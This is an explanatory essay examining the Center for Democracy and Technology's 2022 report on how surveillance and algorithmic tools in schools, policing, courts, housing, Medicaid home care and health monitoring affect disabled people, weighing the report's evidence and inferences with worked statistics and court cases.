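# The 2022 CDT report on ableism and disability discrimination in surveillance technologies

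## What is the report, and what does it argue?

*Ableism And Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* is a report on how monitoring software affects disabled people in the United States. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on technology policy, published it in May 2022. Lydia X. Z. Brown, Ridhi Shetty, Matthew U. Scherer and Andrew Crawford wrote it. They examine software used to watch people and help make decisions about them in education, the criminal legal system, health care and the workplace. They argue mainly that this software harms disabled people disproportionately and that researchers have paid the problem too little attention.

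All four authors were policy counsel at CDT. Brown worked on disability rights and algorithmic fairness, and taught disability studies at Georgetown University. Shetty worked on equity and privacy in data-driven decisions, Scherer on workplace technology, and Crawford on health data. CDT also issued a plain-language edition, *Ableism And Disability Discrimination In Surveillance Technology* (2022), which makes the same case in short sentences and explains words such as "algorithm". Brown drew its cover, which shows three people looking up at a prison, a hospital, a police station and a school, with a walkway joining the hospital to the prison.

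The report grew out of earlier CDT work. In 2020 Brown and Shetty, with Michelle Richardson, wrote about hiring software that can screen out disabled applicants. In 2021 Scherer wrote a report on the health risks of bossware, technology that continuously monitors workers or automates their supervision. In January 2022 CDT sent the White House its *RFI Response* (2022), comments on biometric technology, which identifies people or draws conclusions about them from faces, voices and movements. The comments already contain a short version of the report's argument that technology can reflect prejudice against disabled people because its training data are flawed, because its purpose or design rests on a judgment about their worth, or because nobody thought about disability.

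### Method and evidence

For the report, Brown and colleagues reviewed newspaper investigations, lawsuits, academic studies and government statistics, which they cite in 164 notes. They ran no new experiment or survey, but they draw on earlier CDT surveys. In one of these, 81% of K-12 teachers said their school used software to monitor student activity, though this figure doesn't show whom the monitoring hurts.

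The report also includes four long first-person accounts. Three are mostly about surveillance by people: a remote human proctor, a group of fellow students, and a supervisor with access to an employee's online calendar. The fourth, from a care worker struggling with an electronic timesheet system, is mainly about software going wrong. The accounts fit the subject of surveillance better than that of algorithms, and the report moves rather freely between the two.

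The report uses three kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions. One is a *measured disparity*, a counted difference in outcomes between disabled and nondisabled people. For example, the report cites a study in which students receiving special education were 3.9 times more likely than other students to be referred for a threat assessment, a school procedure for judging whether a student may become violent. The figure is solid evidence of unequal treatment, but it does not show how much any software contributed.

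A *documented case* is a named incident, lawsuit or first-person account of harm. One example is the law school applicant whose remote proctor refused to allow previously agreed bathroom breaks. Such a case can show that a harm happened to someone, but not how often it happens.

An *inference* is a harm that someone predicts from how a tool works, or from findings about another group, without measuring it. Researchers have repeatedly found that face recognition makes more errors on people with darker skin. Brown and colleagues reason that it probably fails many disabled people too, because the photographs used to train it include so few of them. They may well be right, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency whose tests they cite, does not test for differences by disability, so its results cannot settle the question.

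Much of the report is inference, because little research or data was available in 2022. Amy Gaeta, a researcher at Cambridge, complains in *A Disability Theory of Anti-Surveillance Tactics* of a "dearth of scholarship on disability and surveillance". In *Disability Discrimination and Automated Surveillance Technologies*, a 2022 podcast interview with Brown and Shetty by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Shetty gave some reasons for the shortage of data. Many people hide a disability because of stigma. Others have no diagnosis or do not think of themselves as disabled, and the same condition can look very different in two people. Brown added that disabled people have good reason not to give their data to researchers, let alone to companies.

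### Disability, ableism and the law

*Ableism and Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* defines disability broadly, using two existing definitions. The definition from Sins Invalid, a disability justice and performance art group, includes physical and sensory differences, emotional and cognitive disabilities, and chronic or severe illness. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities covers long-term impairments that, in combination with barriers, may keep a person from taking part in society on equal terms. On this view, a flight of stairs is part of what disables a wheelchair user, and an exam program that forbids leaving the screen is part of what disables a student with a bowel disease.

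Such a broad definition makes the evidence harder to combine. Software affects a deaf student and a warehouse worker with diabetes in different ways, so a finding about one may not apply to the other. Brown and colleagues warn that the statistics they cite on school discipline and youth prisons may define disability inconsistently.

The report uses the word *ableism* throughout without defining it. Brown defined it in the CSIS interview as a value system that "assigns or removes value from people" according to real or presumed characteristics. These values shape what people expect a safe student, a productive employee or a healthy person to look like. In short, ableism is valuing people by how closely their bodies and minds match an assumed norm, together with the unequal treatment that follows. CDT's later *To Make Technology Better for Disabled People, Start by Fixing Disability Data* (2024)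 uses the word more narrowly, to mean discrimination against someone for being disabled.

Under Brown's broader definition of ableism, a productivity score built around the average worker's pace can be ableist even before anyone loses a job because of it. A critic using the narrower definition would have to prove that someone had treated a disabled person worse.

The main US law here is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, which prohibits disability discrimination by employers, state and local governments, and businesses open to the public. It often entitles a disabled person to an *accommodation*, which is a change to a rule, test or job, such as extra breaks, that gives them equal access. Employers must provide reasonable accommodations unless doing so would cause them undue hardship.

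Monitoring software makes this right awkward to use. Brown pointed out in the interview that a student can either disclose a disability in advance and hope the school makes allowances, or wait until the software flags them and then try to prove they didn't cheat. Many people never find out what a system recorded about them or how it affected a decision. Shetty thought this was one reason disability discrimination claims over such systems are rare.

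### Five routes to harm

Brown and colleagues arrange the report by setting, so the same five mechanisms recur in school, in court and at work. The examples below are invented.

Software can flag people for departing from a norm. If an exam program treats speech as a sign that someone else is in the room, it may mark a student who can follow hard questions only by reading them aloud as suspicious every few minutes. In *Lydia X. Z. Brown's Statement to the Federal Trade Commission*, made to the US consumer protection agency in September 2022, Brown described programs that evaluate how far students conform to an "arbitrarily defined norm" and said, without giving figures, that disabled students had an "exponentially higher likelihood" of being flagged. In *Disability Justice and Tech*, an interview published that November, Brown made the stronger claim that algorithms measure people against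 a norm and that disabled people fall outside it by definition.

That conclusion seems hasty. Exam software may not distinguish a wheelchair user typing at a desk from anyone else. The harm arises only where a disability affects what the software measures, and someone would have to count how often that happens.

Software can pick up old bias from its training data, the past examples it learns from. If a call center trains its scoring software on calls that managers rated by hand, and those managers marked down agents who stammered, the software will mark them down too, although nobody programmed it to. Gaps in the data also cause problems. If hardly any of the recorded agents had cerebral palsy, the software has little basis for judging an agent who has it.

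Then there are proxies. A *proxy* is a recorded fact that stands in for a trait the system does not record. A court's risk score might ask how many months a defendant worked last year. It holds no medical information, yet a man who spent half the year in the hospital comes out as a worse risk. Deleting a "disability" field would not help him, because there never was one. Proxies are hard to remove, since the same fact may also predict what the court wants to know. Brown and colleagues concede as much about criminal history, which they call the most "reliable" predictor of new criminal activity within the current system. (The quotation marks are theirs. They doubt the records, because arrests depend partly on whom the police choose to stop.)

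The remaining two routes do not depend on the software misjudging anyone. In one, monitoring itself causes injury or distress. For example, a warehouse times the gap between package scans, and a healthy packer stops taking pauses to keep up her pace until she injures her wrists, even though the system measured that pace accurately. Monitoring may therefore disable workers who had no disability before.

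Finally, people may have to accept monitoring to get a service they need. For example, an insurer agrees to pay for a man's powered wheelchair, but only for a model that reports where he goes. He can avoid the tracking only by turning down the wheelchair. The authors call such choices "no-win situations", and they think disabled people face them more often than others do, because disabled people need more equipment and treatment and have fewer respectful and accessible providers to choose from.

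In a post on the findings, which CDT quoted in its newsletter, *How Surveillance Tech Discriminates Against Disabled People* (2022), Brown wrote that disabled people are both "hyper-surveilled" and "often erased". The two terms describe different failures. Institutions that suspect disabled people of being dangerous, deceptive or wasteful use technology on them to catch cheating or fraud. Those who buy or build technology for efficiency or "wellness" forget that disabled people will have to live with it. The man with the tracked wheelchair is hyper-surveilled, while a worker with a chronic illness is erased when an employer sets the pace of work without considering people who need to rest.

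Collecting more data about disabled people is one way to stop overlooking them, but they have reason to fear what others will do with that data.

### Accuracy and purpose

Brown thinks that making software more accurate for disabled people is an inadequate remedy, and sometimes a harmful one. In the CSIS interview, Brown treated errors as a sign of bias, and recalled being able to unlock another Asian person's phone by face. But Brown argued that a tool's accuracy has little bearing on whether it is moral to use it. For example, as face recognition gets better at recognizing people from marginalized groups, police get better at identifying dissenters from those groups at protests, including people who have done nothing but exercise their right to protest.

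Ariana Aboulafia, who leads CDT's work on disability and technology, took up the same case in *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors* (2025). Some companies now sell tools that they say can identify people in masks. Tools that work would especially burden disabled people who need a mask to be safe in a crowd, and tools that work badly could misidentify people. Tools that recognize people by their walk may most easily identify those with an unusual gait. Aboulafia acknowledges that there may not yet be extensive evidence of how such tools affect protesters, so this argument is also an inference.

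Brown goes further than the report, which calls the purposes of many of the tools "questionable at best, and unjust at worst". Speaking alone in *Disability Justice and Tech*, Brown rejected the aim of making the "carceral state", roughly the whole system of police and prisons, fair to disabled people, and wanted that system to end.

Errors still matter to the people misidentified. Face recognition had already led to wrongful arrests by the time the Center for Democracy & Technology sent its comments to the White House. If a system checks a million innocent people and wrongly flags 1% of them, it flags 10,000 people. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would spare 9,000 of them contact with the police, which would presumably matter more to them than the errors that remain. Brown and colleagues are also right that even near-perfect accuracy, at sufficient scale, leaves many people misidentified.

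How much good greater accuracy does depends on whether the tool should be used at all. Automatic captions and voice-controlled appliances help disabled people rely less on others, so reducing their errors is almost entirely beneficial, though the privacy risks remain. Most people would accept the aim of automated proctoring software, which watches people taking remote exams and flags possible cheating. Fewer false flags would remove much of its harm, even if the camera stayed in the student's bedroom. But people who believe the police shouldn't identify anyone in a peaceful crowd would still object to a more accurate camera, because it would save a few people from being misidentified while identifying everyone else more reliably.

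## How does it say monitoring by schools and police harms disabled people?

In the report, monitoring software conflicts most clearly with disability in remote exams, which spread quickly when the COVID-19 pandemic closed exam halls. Automated proctoring software can use the webcam and microphone on a student's own computer, log keystrokes and mouse movements, and record the screen. It often checks the student's identity by matching their face to a photo, then looks for broken rules or unusual behavior. The rules may forbid students to speak aloud, open other programs or leave the camera's view outside scheduled breaks.

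Many disabled people cannot follow such rules. When a student with a bowel disease leaves the room, the software cannot tell whether the student went to the restroom or to look at notes. A screen reader, which reads text aloud to blind people, is a second program, and its voice could be mistaken for a helper's. Dictation software requires the student to talk. If the program tracks gaze, it can mistake involuntary eye movements for glances at notes. Brown and colleagues also expect face matching to cause trouble for people whose faces look unusual because of surgery, tumors or bone conditions. They cite one study in which blind and low-vision people struggled to take usable selfies for a face database.

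Courtney Bergan, who has low vision, post-traumatic stress disorder and a connective tissue disorder, took the law school admission test through a company called ProctorU. Bergan had permission to take breaks between sections to eat, take medication and use the restroom, but the remote proctor refused the breaks and told Bergan to stay on camera. By the last section, Bergan needed the restroom so badly that they were "just clicking through answers". Better software would not have prevented the refusal, because a person made that decision. Bergan also has an eye condition that causes uncontrolled movement, and suspects that software will flag it in a future exam.

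A flag may also do less harm than it seems to. Wichert (2020), in *Grads With Disabilities Left 'Forgotten' In Remote Bar Exams*, interviewed Caitlyn Tallarico, a law graduate with type 1 diabetes who expected to be flagged in the Pennsylvania bar exam whenever her glucose monitor beeped and she had to eat something. David Fine, who chaired the state's board of law examiners, answered that "the flag itself means nothing". He said staff would watch the video, see her doing what she had said she might need to do, and take no action. That is a decent answer if reviewers do their job, but it protects only people who have disclosed their condition, and it doesn't spare them the worry of being flagged during the exam.

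### Gordon v. State Bar of California

California held its October 2020 bar exam mostly online, but the plaintiffs in *Gordon* could not take it remotely with the accommodations they needed. Remote test takers had to stay on camera throughout each session, read the questions on a screen, and write their essays without physical scratch paper. Kara Gordon, Isabel Callejo-Brighton and a man suing as John Doe had disabilities that kept them from meeting one or more of these conditions. The State Bar granted them accommodations such as paper exams and restroom breaks, but only if they took the exam in person, during the pandemic. According to ABA Journal's *No bathroom break allowed?*, the plaintiffs complained that unless they were allowed breaks, people with extra time might go three hours without using a restroom. The plaintiffs offered to scan their bathrooms with a webcam and to let a proctor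 watch their desks over Zoom.

Sixteen days after the plaintiffs sued, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler declined to order the bar to let them test remotely (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020). She found that the rules were neutral because they applied to everyone, and that designing new procedures for roughly 100 people less than a week before the exam would unduly burden the bar. The in-person exam gave each test taker a private hotel room, and the plaintiffs had not seriously challenged the evidence that it was safe. Beeler acknowledged that the bar might be able to accommodate them at later exams.

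The figures in Beeler's order support the plaintiffs' case more than she acknowledged. Of the 657 people with disability accommodations, 195 (30%) were due to test in person, compared with 248 of the 9,386 other test takers (under 3%). People with accommodations were therefore about 11 times as likely to have to test in person. Beeler pointed out that most in-person test takers were not disabled, but that is because disabled people were a small share of all test takers. Not all 195 had to test in person because of the disputed rules, since the bar counted only about 100 people who needed a paper exam, scratch paper or a restroom break during a session. Even those 100 would be 15% of the people with accommodations. Brown and colleagues do not use this evidence of a large disparity.

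In May 2022, the CDT report described the *Gordon* case as pending and did not mention Beeler's ruling. The case had probably ended long before, although Wichert reported that the plaintiffs had asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to step in. An agenda of a State Bar of California committee, apparently from October 2020, lists *Gordon* among the bar's pending lawsuits. A State Bar agenda for a later meeting omits *Gordon* without explanation but still lists three of the other lawsuits.

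Benjamin Kohn, whose conditions include autism and visual impairments, brought a separate suit over the same exam after the bar refused some of the accommodations he asked for. A judge dismissed the case that month, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Escapes ADA Suit Over In-Person Bar Exam* (2020). Four years later the Ninth Circuit revived it, according to the Daily Journal's *Exam taker may sue State Bar over accommodations, 9th Circuit says* (2024). That ruling concerned the bar's immunity from lawsuits as a state body, so it did not decide whether the exam rules discriminated.

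Problems with remote exams have since affected test takers generally. California hired ProctorU, by then doing business as Meazure Learning, for its February 2025 bar exam. ABA Journal's *Judge grants stay in February 2025 California bar examinees' case against ProctorU* reports that test takers complained of server problems, trouble with proctors and useless technical help. The Daily Journal's *State Bar settles suit against Meazure Learning over exam snafu* (2026) reports that the company agreed in 2026 to pay the State Bar $5.25 million and cancel a $1.36 million invoice. The dispute was not about disability, though an unreliable service is presumably worst for people who depend on a proctor to honor their breaks.

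### Threat assessment and school monitoring

Threat assessment relies mostly on people. Someone reports a student, and a team of school staff judges whether the student is dangerous. Companies sell the teams questionnaires and scoring guides, and sometimes predictive analytics. The process may ask staff to consider a student's appearance, interests and friends. A plan from Ventura County, California, lists "deteriorating physical appearance and self-care" as a warning sign of violence, but that phrase could equally describe a student with depression.

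In one New Mexico district, disabled students were 18% of pupils but accounted for 56% of threat assessments in a year. Suppose the district had 1,000 pupils and carried out 100 assessments. The 180 disabled pupils would account for 56 of them, or about 31 per 100 pupils. The other 820 would account for 44, or about 5.4 per 100. Dividing one rate by the other gives

(0.56 / 0.18) / (0.44 / 0.82) ≈ 5.8

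so the rate for disabled pupils was nearly six times the rate for everyone else.

The 3.9 mentioned earlier, from a 2020 study by Dewey Cornell and Jennifer Maeng, is lower, but it covers special education students rather than all disabled students. The New Mexico district also looks extreme on race. Black students were 2.6% of its pupils and 9.6% of those assessed, so they were assessed at about four times the rate of everyone else. Cornell and Maeng found that Black students were only 1.3 times as likely as white students to be referred. The New Mexico figures come from a newspaper investigation, and reporters have good reason to look where a gap is wide, so the 3.9 is probably a better guide to what is usual.

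Neither figure isolates the effect of software, which would require comparing referrals before and after schools bought a program, or comparing similar schools with and without one. The figures also don't show how many referrals were unjustified. In Oregon, a school treated an autistic high school student as a possible shooter although he had made no threat. In the New Mexico district, a school referred an autistic elementary student who had bitten and hit a teacher during a meltdown. There had been some violence in his case, so the question is whether a threat assessment is a sensible response to a distressed child.

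Brown and colleagues also cite contrary research from Virginia, led by Cornell, which found no disparity in disciplinary outcomes among white, Black and Hispanic students who had gone through threat assessment. They say threat assessment teams avoid racial bias only "at a superficial level", which seems a little ungenerous. But the finding concerns race rather than disability, and it covers only what happened after a referral. If schools refer students from one group four times as often as others, and discipline the same share of referred students from every group, that group is still disciplined four times as often through this process.

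Other software searches students' posts and messages for signs of violence or self-harm. Some programs use a fixed list of words, so a student who writes that they "bombed" an exam can set off an alert. In a CDT survey, 43% of the teachers whose schools monitored student activity said their schools used the software for discipline. Monitoring is much more common on school-issued devices than on family-owned ones, so students whose families can't afford a computer are monitored more.

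More sophisticated programs analyze the meaning of language, but they can get it wrong too. One study found that hate speech detectors were 2.2 times as likely to flag tweets written in African American English. Brown and colleagues expect similar mistakes with students whose disabilities affect how they write, which is plausible, but they are inferring it from evidence about a different group.

In the report's longest example of social media monitoring, fellow students, rather than software, watched the accounts of a disabled student of color, whom the report calls Ali. They mistook a joke about a wild party for a threat to burn down a building. Ali won an appeal against what amounted to expulsion, but the university still kept Ali off campus for a couple of years.

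Some schools also install microphones that monitor for screams, threats or angry voices and alert staff. ProPublica, a news organization, found hundreds of false alarms from laughing, coughing and locker doors. Students with cerebral palsy or hearing loss may have trouble controlling their volume, and Brown added in the CSIS interview that some disabled students are more likely to drop or slam things. These students may well set off the microphones more often, though Brown and colleagues cite no test of the microphones with disabled students.

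### Predictive policing

Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crime will happen (place-based) or who will be involved (person-based). The Los Angeles Police Department did both. Under Operation LASER, which it began developing in 2008, it gave people points to identify "chronic offenders". People gained points for being on parole or probation, having a gang label in police records, or being stopped on foot or in a car. Officers watch people with high scores and so stop them more often, and each stop raises their scores further, even if they have done nothing wrong.

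Chicago began a program in 2013 that used arrest records and social networks to estimate who was likely to be involved in a shooting. Upturn, a civil rights organization, found that about a third of the people on the resulting list had no record as perpetrators or victims of a crime. It also found that being on the list predicted later arrest, which Brown and colleagues call a self-fulfilling prophecy. They may be right, but a list that correctly identified people at risk would also predict arrests. Los Angeles ended its original programs in 2019 and 2020, and Chicago ended its program in January 2020, though critics say both departments kept using similar methods.

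Brown and colleagues connect these programs to disability through race and poverty. Disability itself is not among the scoring factors they describe, but it is more common in communities of color, and disabled people tend to have lower incomes. Police already concentrate on poor and nonwhite neighborhoods, so place-based software trained on police records will send more officers to places where many disabled people live.

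This is an inference. Each step is reasonable, but the overall effect could be small. Suppose a tenth of a city's residents live in targeted areas, where 15% of people are disabled, compared with 12% elsewhere. Then about 12% of disabled residents live in targeted areas, compared with just under 10% of nondisabled residents. Disabled people would be only about a quarter more likely to be exposed to the extra policing. Real cities could have a much wider gap or almost none, and the report gives no figures for any of them.

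The argument is stronger for a program run by the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida. (Brown placed it in Broward County in the CSIS interview, apparently by mistake.) The office kept secret lists of students it thought might commit crimes. It could list a student for getting D grades, missing three or four days in a quarter, or being a victim of domestic violence. A student with a chronic illness can easily miss four days, and one without proper support at school can easily get a D. These criteria are close proxies for disability, and the police could list children without suspecting them of any crime. But Brown and colleagues do not give the share of listed students who were disabled, so even here the disproportionate effect on disabled students is an inference.

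The report cites Erin McCauley's 2017 study of arrests by age 28 for the claim that disabled people are almost 44% more likely to be arrested. This is a relative difference, so if 30 of every 100 nondisabled people had been arrested by that age, about 43 of every 100 disabled people would have been. McCauley measured the disparity across arrests of all kinds, whether or not software played any part.

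The report also claims that people with developmental disabilities are at least seven times more likely to encounter police, citing a 2001 article in an FBI magazine. The article was published seven years before Los Angeles started work on LASER. An encounter with police also doesn't have to involve suspicion or arrest.

### Courts and housing

Arrest records matter long after an arrest because courts and landlords also use them. Courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial or on parole. In 2016, ProPublica examined one such tool, COMPAS, in Broward County and found that it wrongly labeled Black people as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. That year, in *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges continue to use COMPAS in sentencing, but not to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long.

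Brown and colleagues identify several common inputs that can act as proxies for disability:

- Education, because schools may have denied a disabled student the support they needed.
- Past arrests and convictions, which disabled people are more likely to have.
- Employment history, because disabled people have higher unemployment and face discrimination in hiring.
- Stable housing, because disabled people have lower incomes on average and are more often homeless.
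- Family and community support, which can count against people who live alone, have left abusive relatives or have had their children taken away.

The effect of these proxies depends on how much weight a tool gives each one. A tool that relied almost entirely on past convictions would barely penalize someone for living alone. Researchers could use ProPublica's method to measure the effect by comparing how often a tool wrongly rates disabled and nondisabled people as high risk, but the report cites no such comparison.

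Its housing example is Carmen Arroyo's lawsuit against CoreLogic, a tenant-screening company. Arroyo wanted her disabled adult son, Mikhail, to move in with her. CoreLogic's system reported a "criminal court action" without giving details, and he was turned down. The record concerned an arrest and citation for minor shoplifting. He had never been convicted, the charge had been withdrawn, and he argued that he was no longer physically able to shoplift. Brown and colleagues argue that the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, lets landlords consider only convictions that are relevant to the tenancy. The case was still pending when they wrote.

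Mikhail Arroyo spent a year in an institution because he couldn't move in with his mother. No other example in the report's sections on schools and policing connects software so directly to such a serious harm. But a system that treats an arrest as disqualifying would also reject a nondisabled applicant with the same record. His disability made rejection more harmful, because his alternative was an institution rather than another apartment.

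## How does it say monitoring in health care and at work harms disabled people?

Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays attendants to help disabled people wash, dress, eat and use the toilet at home. Without this help, many recipients would have to live in institutions. The health policy organization KFF estimates in *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* (2026) that over 5 million people use Medicaid home care. Electronic visit verification (EVV) systems log the attendants' visits. The official purpose is to check on the workers, but Brown and colleagues point out that the logs also record the lives of the people receiving care.

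### What EVV records

Congress made electronic visit verification (EVV) compulsory in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the page *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)* from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), states had to use EVV for personal care by January 2020 and for home health care by January 2023, or lose up to 1% in federal funding. Almost every state got an extra year for personal care.

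The system must record the type of service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the location, and the start and end times. HHS OIG's *Colorado Could Improve Its Electronic Visit Verification System* (2026), an audit by the federal health department's inspector general, describes how this works in one state. The attendant checks in on arrival with a phone app or by calling the system, which uses GPS or caller ID to identify the client, and checks out the same way. The care agency then bills Medicaid, and the state is supposed to reject any claim that lacks a matching record.

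The law requires a location but not GPS, since a call from the client's landline can also show where the attendant is. CMS accepts GPS as one option, and a CMS official told a public forum in 2018 that the agency could not prohibit states from using it. States and software companies therefore decide whether to track attendants by GPS, and many have chosen to. *Understanding the Technological Landscape of Home Health Aides*, a review of phone apps, found 25 that monitored aides in the home, 17 of which reported the aides' GPS location in real time.

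Brown and colleagues say EVV programs also require a record of the "exact tasks performed", which produces a detailed history of when someone needed help with the toilet or with medication. Some systems may record this much detail, but federal law requires only the type of service. In Colorado, auditors sampled 50 claims from clients who hire and manage their own attendants, and all the timesheets contained only basic information such as the date, the hours and the name of the program.

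The auditors thought this was too little. They recommended that attendants record enough detail to show they had done the tasks in the client's care plan, and they asked CMS to review an estimated $45.7 million in federal payments. Colorado disagreed, saying its federally approved program does not require task-by-task records. These clients are not yet subject to the intimate log that Brown and colleagues feared, but the federal auditors want something close to it.

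### Lost pay and time

Wiley Reading, who has ADHD, told Brown and colleagues that EVV had made his timesheets "an absolute nightmare". He had worked for seven years as a carer for a woman with cerebral palsy. The system could not record two carers at once, although his client needed two at some doctor's appointments, where she used a lift to get in and out of her wheelchair. It also could not record errands away from her home. He lost pay if he made a mistake and didn't fix it within a short window, and sometimes because the system itself produced a wrong timesheet.

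The six items required by federal law don't rule out a second carer or a trip to the pharmacy, so these faults probably lie in the system Reading had to use rather than in the law. But the law left design to the states, and other workers have had similar trouble. For *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*, Miller, Breslin and Chapman (2021) interviewed eight care workers and 12 people receiving care in Ohio, Illinois and Texas. System errors made workers' paychecks wrong or late, and many clients thought this discouraged people from taking or keeping the job. Logging in could also delay urgent help at the start of a shift, such as getting a client to the restroom. Systems that check identity by voice may fail to recognize people with speech disorders.

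Mateescu interviewed advocates, activists and twenty workers and care recipients for *Electronic Visit Verification*, and likewise found that EVV shifts unacknowledged work onto both workers and recipients. The samples in both studies are too small to show how common these problems are, but they do show that Reading's experience was not unique.

Some of the people Miller and colleagues interviewed saw benefits in EVV. It gave workers a reason to arrive on time, which mattered most for older people with cognitive limitations who could not keep track of their carers. Clients who can't report a missed visit have a strong interest in some kind of check. When EVV worked, it also kept more accurate records than paper timesheets.

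### Care outside the home

Disability advocates also object that EVV ties care to the home. Colorado lets attendants help clients at a park, a church or a doctor's office, but the app shows a red X if the attendant checks in or out away from the client's residence. The auditors sampled 160 claims and found 16 with location flags that nobody had reviewed and corrected, so they could not verify where those visits took place. Care away from home therefore creates paperwork, which gives an agency that wants clean records a reason to discourage it.

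Gibson and Williams (2022) go further in *Who's in Charge?*, writing that EVV has "effectively eliminated" disabled people's freedom to decide when and where they receive care. That claim is too strong for a state with Colorado's rules. They also describe trackers issued to the disabled person, which critics have compared to ankle monitors because they report the person's location even outside care hours. Colorado's app is much less invasive because it records GPS coordinates only at check-in and check-out, though clients may have little choice about which kind of system they get.

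Brown and colleagues call the result an "impossible choice" between surveillance at home and life in an institution. That is roughly true for someone who needs daily help and cannot pay for it privately. But the choice is worse under some systems than others, and a landline call that records when an attendant arrived is a minor intrusion to accept in order to stay at home.

### Does EVV reduce fraud?

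The government had reasons to worry about fraud. Medicaid spending on personal care grew from about $10.9 billion in 2012 to $13.3 billion in 2015, according to MACPAC's *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019), a brief from the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. Over the same period, convictions of personal care providers and attendants rose by 33%. Attendants work in private homes, where nobody else may notice if they don't turn up.

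But the expected savings were small. Miller and colleagues report that the Congressional Budget Office projected EVV would save $290 million over ten years. That averages $29 million a year, about 0.2% of what Medicaid spent on personal care in 2015. Ohio alone has spent about $146 million on its system since 2016, according to the Ohio Auditor of State's *Ohio Department of Medicaid Moving Toward Electronic Verification Requirement* (2024), but the state still processed more than half of its home health services in 2022 without EVV.

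The best sign that EVV might reduce fraud is a drop in convictions. KFF reports 298 fraud convictions involving personal care attendants in fiscal 2024, compared with an average of well over 400 a year from 2015 to 2022, before EVV was fully in place. Attendants' share of all Medicaid fraud convictions also fell, from 43% to 36%, so a general slowdown in prosecutions can't explain the whole drop.

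But the number of convictions depends on enforcement as well as on how much fraud there is. EVV should raise convictions at first if it catches more fraud and lower them if it deters fraud, so either result could count as success. A better test would compare states that adopted EVV early with states that waited, which KFF's figures don't do. In June 2024, the inspector general announced a federal evaluation of how states use EVV data, and KFF described it as still under way in February 2026.

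Many records also have little value as evidence. The auditors estimated that 52% of Colorado's personal care claims in the year to June 2024 broke EVV rules. In 62 of the 160 sampled claims, the agency had typed in at least one visit afterward, so nobody could verify it electronically. For one client, the agency had typed in all 185 of the year's records this way. The state also paid a claim that averaged about 121 hours of care a day. The provider said it had billed months of delayed claims under a few dates, which may be true, but the state's system didn't flag the impossible total.

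Wachira and Kiriama (2026), in *Electronic Visit Verification as a Fraud Surveillance Instrument*, studied 15,172 visits logged by one Massachusetts agency over about five months. The system raised location flags on 83.6% of them, too many for the flags to be of much use in finding the dishonest ones. Other patterns look more suspicious. One employee logged 1,304 of 1,441 visits at exactly eight minutes, and some workers would have had to travel between towns at 87 to 230 miles per hour. Wachira and Kiriama call these speeds mathematical proof of fabrication, but a faulty GPS reading or a late check-in could also produce them.

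They also found that agencies can often clear the flags themselves. One software vendor confirmed that an agency can change a flagged visit to a verified one before the state receives the record. This matters because agencies, rather than attendants, may be responsible for much of the missing money. In a Massachusetts case they cite, the co-owner of a home health agency defrauded Medicaid of at least $100 million by billing for services nobody provided. An owner who invents visits could presumably clear the flags too, while an honest attendant loses a day's pay over a missed check-out. OnLabor's *Electronic Visit Verification Surveils Homecare Workers and Clients* complains that EVV scrutinizes workers, unlike billing audits, which hold companies to account.

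CMS's *Ohio Focused Program Integrity Review Final Report* (2026) suggests a more promising use of the data, which is to look for providers with unusually many manual entries. Meanwhile, states are getting stricter about individual visits. Ohio said in 2024 that it would phase in EVV as a condition of payment, and Massachusetts planned to start enforcing its billing checks no earlier than July 2026. These rules may stop some false claims, but they also make the kind of error Reading described more harmful.

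### Sensor pills and medical devices

In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Abilify MyCite, an antipsychotic pill with a sensor inside. After someone swallows the pill, the sensor signals a patch on the skin, which sends a record to a phone app. The patient can share the record with a doctor or relative. The system is meant to show whether people are taking their medication, since a doctor who sees no improvement may not know whether the drug has failed or the patient has stopped taking it.

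Brown and colleagues object that people with psychiatric disabilities, like anyone else, may want to decide for themselves whether to follow a doctor's advice, perhaps because they have had a second opinion. Consent doesn't fully resolve this, because a patient may find it hard to refuse a doctor or insurer who controls access to treatment. The objection would be weaker if the sensor clearly improved people's health, but when the FDA approved it, the agency noted that nobody had shown it made patients more likely to take the drug. Proteus Digital Health, which made the sensor, filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and the drug's manufacturer, Otsuka, bought its assets.

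Brown and colleagues have firmer evidence of harm from a more ordinary device, the CPAP machine, which keeps the airways of people with sleep apnea open at night and can transmit data on how often they use it. ProPublica found in 2018 that an insurer was using this data to decide whether to pay for the equipment. Someone who sleeps badly with the mask on could therefore lose coverage while still trying to get used to it.

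### Predicting mental illness

Data can also reveal a disability that someone has never disclosed. In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, a mental health hotline, was sharing supposedly anonymized conversation data with a company that designed customer service software. The hotline ended the arrangement within days.

Brown and colleagues also say that researchers have built a model that "could accurately predict" Twitter users' future diagnoses of mental illness. They cite a 2017 study by Andrew Reece and colleagues, who collected almost 280,000 tweets from 204 people, 105 with a history of depression and 99 without. The model looked for differences in mood, writing style and context, and could distinguish the two groups even from tweets posted before a first diagnosis. Reece and colleagues repeated the analysis for post-traumatic stress disorder with 174 people. They said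 their depression model compared well with family doctors' average success in diagnosing depression, though on a different population.

This is an impressive result, but "accurately predict" overstates it. The researchers already knew who had been diagnosed and looked back at earlier tweets. About half of their sample had depression, far more than in the general population, which greatly changes what a positive result means.

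A hypothetical model might catch 80% of people who will become depressed and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else. These rates are invented, not Reece's. In a sample like his, the model would flag 84 people correctly and about 10 wrongly, so roughly nine in ten flags would be right. In a group of 1,000 people, of whom 50 will become depressed, it would flag 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, so only about three in ten flags would be right.

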